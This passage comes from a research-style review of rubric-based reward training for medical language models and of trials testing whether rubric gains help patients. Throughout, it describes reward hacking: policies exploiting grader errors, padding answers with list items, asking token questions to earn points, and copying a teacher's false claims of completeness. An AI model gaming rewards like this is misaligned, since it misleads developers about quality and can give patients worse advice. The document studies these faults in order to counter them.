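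The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so the team collected them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric, a grader scores the collected answers, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to distinguish the two highest-scoring answers. The cycle then repeats. In one example, a girl has pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers diagnose an infected clot in a vein behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric gives points for urgent imaging, which only one of them mentions, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. One point of that difference comes from a new criterion about other nerves the clot may affect, so refinement can also add items that encourage longer lists.

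The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical questions with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

| Rubric | HealthBench | Win rate against Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 30.0 | 21.7% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 29.1 | 22.4% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 31.6 | 26.5% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 33.5 | 31.4% |
| Revised with four pairs from 16 different models | 35.1 | 34.4% |

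GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The team used the same model for both to keep disagreements between rubric writer and judge out of the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than independent quality. The 5.1-point gain on HealthBench is better evidence because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria.

Refining the rubrics also delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. In longer runs, models trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up until late in training. Even under the most refined rubrics, the answer GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher in fewer than half of the pairs of stronger answers, with ties counted as failures.

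### Credit that depends on other criteria

Better criteria must still be combined into a score. Lv and colleagues found that cancelling a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails lowered HealthBench scores. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit instead. Before training, a language model reads each question and rubric and draws links between the criteria. A dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit when a weak prerequisite fails and 20% when a strong one fails. A third type of link switches a criterion off entirely if the situation it applies to doesn't arise.

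If $p_i$ is the grader's probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, the adjusted value is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\left[\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right]$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on and $\lambda_{ji}$ is 0.6, 0.2 or 0. The reward is the usual weighted sum with $\hat q_i$ in place of the verdicts.

Suppose the advice on feeding and cold baths depends strongly on telling the parent to go to hospital. A reply that contains everything except the referral then scores $(5+0.2\times 8)/23$, or 0.29, instead of 0.57. The more useful reply, which gives only the referral, now scores higher because it keeps its 0.43, whereas it scored zero under ProRubric's blocks.

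On 500 held-out HealthBench questions, GEAR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 56.7 to 62.9, averaged over three runs. With random links, the score was 55.8. The gain held when GPT-4.1, which had no part in training, graded the answers, with an average of 61.5 against 55.2 across two starting models. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers from the study's three benchmarks, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct.

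GEAR also takes away credit that an answer has earned. When a prerequisite was probably met according to the grader's scores, the criterion that depended on it still kept only 27% of its credit on average. On cases that people had labelled, it kept 65%. Some of the gain may therefore come from simply giving secondary criteria less weight. GEAR cannot supply a missing criterion, and a wrong link between criteria can cancel a penalty that the answer deserves.

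Exam scoring offers another replacement for the sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality $\theta$. In the standard two-parameter model, the probability of meeting criterion $j$ is

$$P(z_j=1\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A network predicts both from the wording of the question and the criterion. This requires all the criteria to rise with the same quality, which is doubtful for medical rubrics. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training run, answers came to meet more presence-based criteria and slightly fewer absence-based ones.

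### Leaving out criteria at random

A model benefits most from a trick when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward unreliable by removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. The method scores all 16 answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly, and it uses the full rubric for testing.

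Suppose an answer leads its group by $u$ points. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead that remains, $\tilde u$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. With half the criteria missing, a 10-point lead shrinks to 5 on average however the answer earned it. If it came from a single 10-point criterion, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and if it came from ten 1-point criteria, about 1.6. Dropout thus favours broad improvement over a single exploit. Unfortunately, the referral to hospital is also a single 10-point criterion, and dropout makes its reward just as noisy. The paper suggests exempting essential criteria but does not test this.

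The team trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers on HealthBench Hard. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
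| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. At 8 billion parameters, the best checkpoints scored 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria missing, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout.

The medical gains are also no larger than the variation between runs. When the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with 50% dropout, the score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, level with the score without dropout. The evidence for dropout is stronger in science, where the 8-billion-parameter model's late score rose from 50.4 to 57.4.

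Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward the same statement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the medical runs the paper compares, but in an earlier pair of runs at 4 billion parameters it scored lower, at 25.1 against 26.2 for ordinary dropout.

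### Training without a grader

If no grader supplies the reward, the policy cannot learn to exploit one. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the grader with a teacher, a frozen model that receives the rubric along with the question. The student model receives only the question and writes an answer. At each token $t$, the teacher computes how likely it would be to write each possible next token, given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

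$$\min_{\pi_S}\ \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the text so far and $D$ a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. This quantity is close to what Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap estimates, so the method in effect trains directly on what they used as a warning sign. The student also gets feedback on every token, whereas a rubric score gives one number per answer.

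Distillation does not fix a flawed rubric, though. If the rubric gives points for asking about feeding, the teacher will tend to do so, and the student will copy it. The student can also pick up the teacher's bad habits, as probably happened with the claims of completeness in *OPD Before RL*. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* tells its teacher to satisfy the rubric without referring to it, but the teacher in *OPD Before RL* had a similar instruction. The grader also still influences the reported results, which come from the checkpoints with the best rubric scores.

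The method needs a rubric for every training question, and *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses the same idea to produce these rubrics. A teacher model that has the reference answer guides a student model that writes rubrics from the question alone. Any gaps in those rubrics would carry over into later training.

### Ensembles of reward models

Before rubrics became common, researchers tried to prevent reward hacking by combining several reward models, so that a policy would have to exploit flaws in all of them at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single models, and that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

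Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need and made them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share one network with several output heads, average the parameters of separately trained models, or send each question to specialised parts of one model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gets some of the effect of an ensemble from a single grader, since each random selection of criteria acts as a slightly different reward. But if GPT-4o-mini accepts "dosing always depends on age" as a question about the baby's age, it will do so whenever that criterion is selected.

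### Which fault each method addresses

| Method | Main fault addressed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anti-gaming criteria | Style, such as self-praise | Tricks that nobody has noticed yet |
| Criteria added during training | Missing criteria | Bad new criteria, and longer answers |
| Rubrics refined on excellent answers | Missing criteria | Grader error, and late over-optimisation |
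| Dependency graph | Summation | Missing criteria, and wrong links |
| Item response scoring | Summation | Criteria that don't measure one common quality |
| Rubric Dropout | Style and grader error that exploit a few fixed criteria | Mistakes the grader makes on many criteria |
| Rubric-guided self-distillation | Grader error | Flaws in the checklist, and the teacher's habits |
| Ensembles of reward models | Grader error | Mistakes that all members share |

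The medical results for Rubric Dropout, GEAR and the refined rubrics of *Chasing the Tail* all have some independent check. Rubric Dropout's check is the strictest, because the questions, the criteria and the company behind the grader all differ from those in training. GEAR was tested with a separate grader, but its training and test questions both came from HealthBench. *Chasing the Tail* used physicians' criteria for one of its two measures.

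The method tested most strictly also showed the smallest improvement, about 2 points for the largest model, compared with 5 or 6 for the other two methods. The studies used different models and versions of HealthBench, so these results don't show which method is best. Still, the difference suggests testing GEAR and the refined rubrics on new questions, with a grader from another company, before relying on their larger gains.

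## Whether rubric gains reach physicians and patients

Most of the gains reported for these training methods are rubric scores, and another language model usually did the independent check. A higher score helps the parent of the feverish baby only if the new answer is better advice and the parent can get it from the model and act on it. Physicians, patients and members of the public have taken part in studies of these steps, though often with models that are now two years old.

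### OpenAI's physician comparison

The best evidence that newer models give better medical answers comes from OpenAI's June 2026 post *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. The company asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several OpenAI models, reviewing 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions.

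The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reproduces a chart in which GPT-5.5 Instant beats GPT-4o and the physicians on all five criteria, with its highest score, 89.9%, for instruction following. The model also made fewer mistakes such as missing a warning sign or a needed referral, failing to ask for missing facts, or ignoring what care is available locally. These mistakes are harder to dismiss as a matter of taste than an overall rating is.

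OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and its post does not state whether the panel knew who had written each answer, how many physicians were on it, how often they agreed, or how long the answers were. Even without names, a reply with headings, bullet points and a friendly closing line is easy to recognise as ChatGPT's. Length could also affect the ratings, because completeness is one of the five criteria and a physician typing by hand may stop after four good sentences.

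Blinding alone probably wouldn't remove the models' advantage. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), blinded raters scored 288 answers to questions about glucose-monitor readings, half written by clinicians and half by a language-model system. The system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy. Raters reported major safety concerns equally rarely, in three of 432 ratings for each group. A large lead in overall quality therefore may not mean that patients would be any safer.

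The comparison with older models is more relevant to rubric gains than the comparison with physicians. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant improved substantially on a combination of its health benchmarks, so rubric scores and physicians' ratings rose together, although the length-adjusted gain over GPT-5.3 Instant on full HealthBench was only 1.8 points. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Instant are two years apart and differ in far more than rubric training, so even a badly gamed rubric might rank them correctly. Developers mostly use rubric scores to choose between versions that are much more similar, and the published results don't show whether physicians would agree with those choices.

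In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised clinical tools both on benchmarks and in clinicians' ratings of answers to real queries. The same limitation applies here, because agreement between the two measures about which group was better tells us little about small differences in score.

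### Flagged errors in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT's health conversations, which total billions of messages a week. According to its post, the share of responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. The questions came from real users, so nobody chose them to suit a benchmark.

The Decoder describes this as a 71% drop in incorrect health statements, which goes beyond what OpenAI claimed. The monitors flag possible errors. They can flag a true statement or miss a false one, and OpenAI doesn't report how often either happens. OpenAI also doesn't report the starting rate. A fall from 10% of responses to 2.9% would remove ten times as many flagged responses as a fall from 1% to 0.29%.

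With so many messages, chance can't explain the fall. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench were about 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, so the fall probably isn't due to shorter answers with fewer claims to flag. The monitors or the mix of questions may have changed, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May, makes fewer of the mistakes the monitors can detect. A monitor for false statements would probably miss omissions, such as not referring a patient to hospital.

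### What people get from a model

A team led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether members of the public make better medical decisions with a language model. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking* (2026) reports that the randomised trial had 1,298 participants in Britain and ten scenarios, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. All participants had to decide what was wrong and what to do. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

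| | Models given the scenario directly | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. They correctly named the condition less often than people using search engines, who did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

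The parent of a sick baby mainly needs to know where to go for care. Accuracy on that question dropped by only about 12 points, while the drop in naming the condition, which attracted the most attention, was 60 points. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose wrongly about where to go in almost 44% of cases, so poor communication explains only part of the bad decisions about what to do.

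In about 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants often left out important facts or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading replies. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to rest in a dark room.

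### Gaming or a failure to communicate?

A rubric gain that doesn't help patients isn't necessarily gaming, because the model may give better answers when it has the facts, even if users don't supply them or don't follow the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a prepared case and what a patient first says. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

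Suppose the parent writes only "My baby feels hot and won't settle." A model could score 1.0 on the infant-fever question, which states the age and temperature, and still fail this parent by suggesting lighter clothes. Better grading of the original question would not help. The model has to ask how old the baby is and respond correctly if the parent says three weeks.

HealthBench has criteria for seeking missing facts, but it scores a single reply, so a model earns points for asking and never has to use the answer. A model could learn to end every reply with a question without getting better at taking a history.

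The Oxford trial did not test rubric scores, and it ran in late 2024, before OpenAI released HealthBench. Newer models may do better with the public. OpenAI's panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than older models to ask for missing context. That change could help, but no one has tested whether it would lead people to better decisions.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, measured the effects of clinicians using AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, with real patients. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

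*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In relative terms, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

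The team also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the visits with the same instructions. The table shows the percentage reduction in errors according to each.

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Investigations | 10.3 | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0 | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| Treatment | 12.7 | 21.5 | 19.1 |

GPT-4.1's ratings showed a much larger benefit for history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because AI Consult also uses a language model to assess the clinicians' notes. This resembles rubric training, with clinicians in place of the policy. Penda told each clinician how often their visits ended on a red alert and how they compared with their colleagues. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended on a red alert fell from between 35% and 40%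 to 20%, and the notes became longer. The clinicians may have learned partly to treat patients better and partly to write notes that an OpenAI model flags less often. Two other OpenAI models would then overrate the improvement.

The physicians could also have underestimated the reduction in errors. Pairs of physicians agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a visit contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.223), and random mistakes by raters make a real reduction look smaller. Either way, the physicians found fewer errors, so gaming can explain at most part of the improvement.

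*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a later randomised trial, measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often approved the treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult (odds ratio 1.71). But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure favoured the tool, but its confidence interval included 1 (0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08).

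The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Treatment failure was so rare that even much better care could change only a few outcomes.

The experts considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. A better model would not have helped much in the visits where clinicians ignored the advice.

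### One model with two sets of instructions

Both Penda studies compare a tool with no tool, so neither can show whether a model with a higher rubric score would have helped more. This limitation is typical. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common designs as physicians against models, physicians with and without a model, and models with and without physicians.

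Other studies assess a single system. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE interviewed patients with urgent problems at a primary care clinic, and its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports the assistant's score of 0.68 on HealthBench Hard and, separately, physicians' opinions on whether it saved them time. The study had no lower-scoring version for comparison, so these opinions can't show whether the score matters.

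A Google study comes closer by changing only a model's instructions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had minimal instructions for a randomly chosen group and followed set steps for the others, such as gathering background, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor.

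Blinded clinicians judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones, and found no significant difference in safety. Among users, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit after a structured conversation, compared with 57.0% after an ordinary one. An improvement that clinicians see in the text can therefore coincide with one that patients report.

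However, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' and users' ratings across individual conversations. They conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. That may well be true, but they tested for correlations above 0.30, so they could have missed weaker ones. Most clinician ratings were also so high that they left little variation to correlate. Only 59 people reported back after seeing a doctor, too few to show whether the visits went better. The study also did not measure rubric scores, so it is mainly useful here as a model for one that does.

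### A direct test

A direct test would give two groups of participants different checkpoints from the same training run, the later one scoring perhaps ten points higher on HealthBench. Both groups would have the same prompt and interface. If the later checkpoint wrote longer answers, a third group could use it with an instruction to match the length of the earlier one's answers.

As in the Oxford trial, members of the public would receive scenarios for which doctors had already agreed on the right level of care. One participant would learn that the baby is three weeks old and has a temperature of 38.5 °C, and would have to decide what to tell the model. Before starting, the researchers would register the share of participants who choose the right level of care as the one main measure. They would count dangerous delays separately. Blinded physicians would read the conversations without a rubric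 and mark false or dangerous advice. They would also judge each checkpoint's answers to the complete scenarios, to separate how well the model can answer from how much it helps participants.

| Physicians' view of answers to complete scenarios | Participants' decisions | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint better | Better | The rubric gain is real and reaches users |
| Later checkpoint better | No better | The answers improved, but people don't obtain or use them |
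| No difference | No better | The rubric gain is gaming |
| No difference | Better | The later checkpoint is easier to talk to or understand |

The study must be large enough that a finding of no difference would be informative. If 44% of participants choose correctly with the earlier checkpoint, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 1,080 people per group, each deciding on one scenario (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, and more if each clinician treated many of them. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

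Decisions on invented scenarios are a less meaningful outcome than recovery, but they are a sensible place to start, and they put nobody at risk from the worse checkpoint. Replacing the participants with simulated patients would defeat the purpose, even though it would cost less, because Nature Asia (2026) reports that simulated conversations failed to predict the problems that real users had in the Oxford trial.

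Patient satisfaction would be a poor main measure. At Penda, patients who received medicines that reviewing physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been content because they got the medicine they wanted. A model trained or selected to please such patients could end up recommending unnecessary drugs.

Comparing two checkpoints would test only one part of one training run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose until about step 250 and then fell, so comparing steps 0 and 200 might show a benefit, while comparing steps 200 and 450 would show none. The researchers would need at least three checkpoints from each run, and runs with different training graders and rubrics, to learn how well rubric gains predict better decisions.
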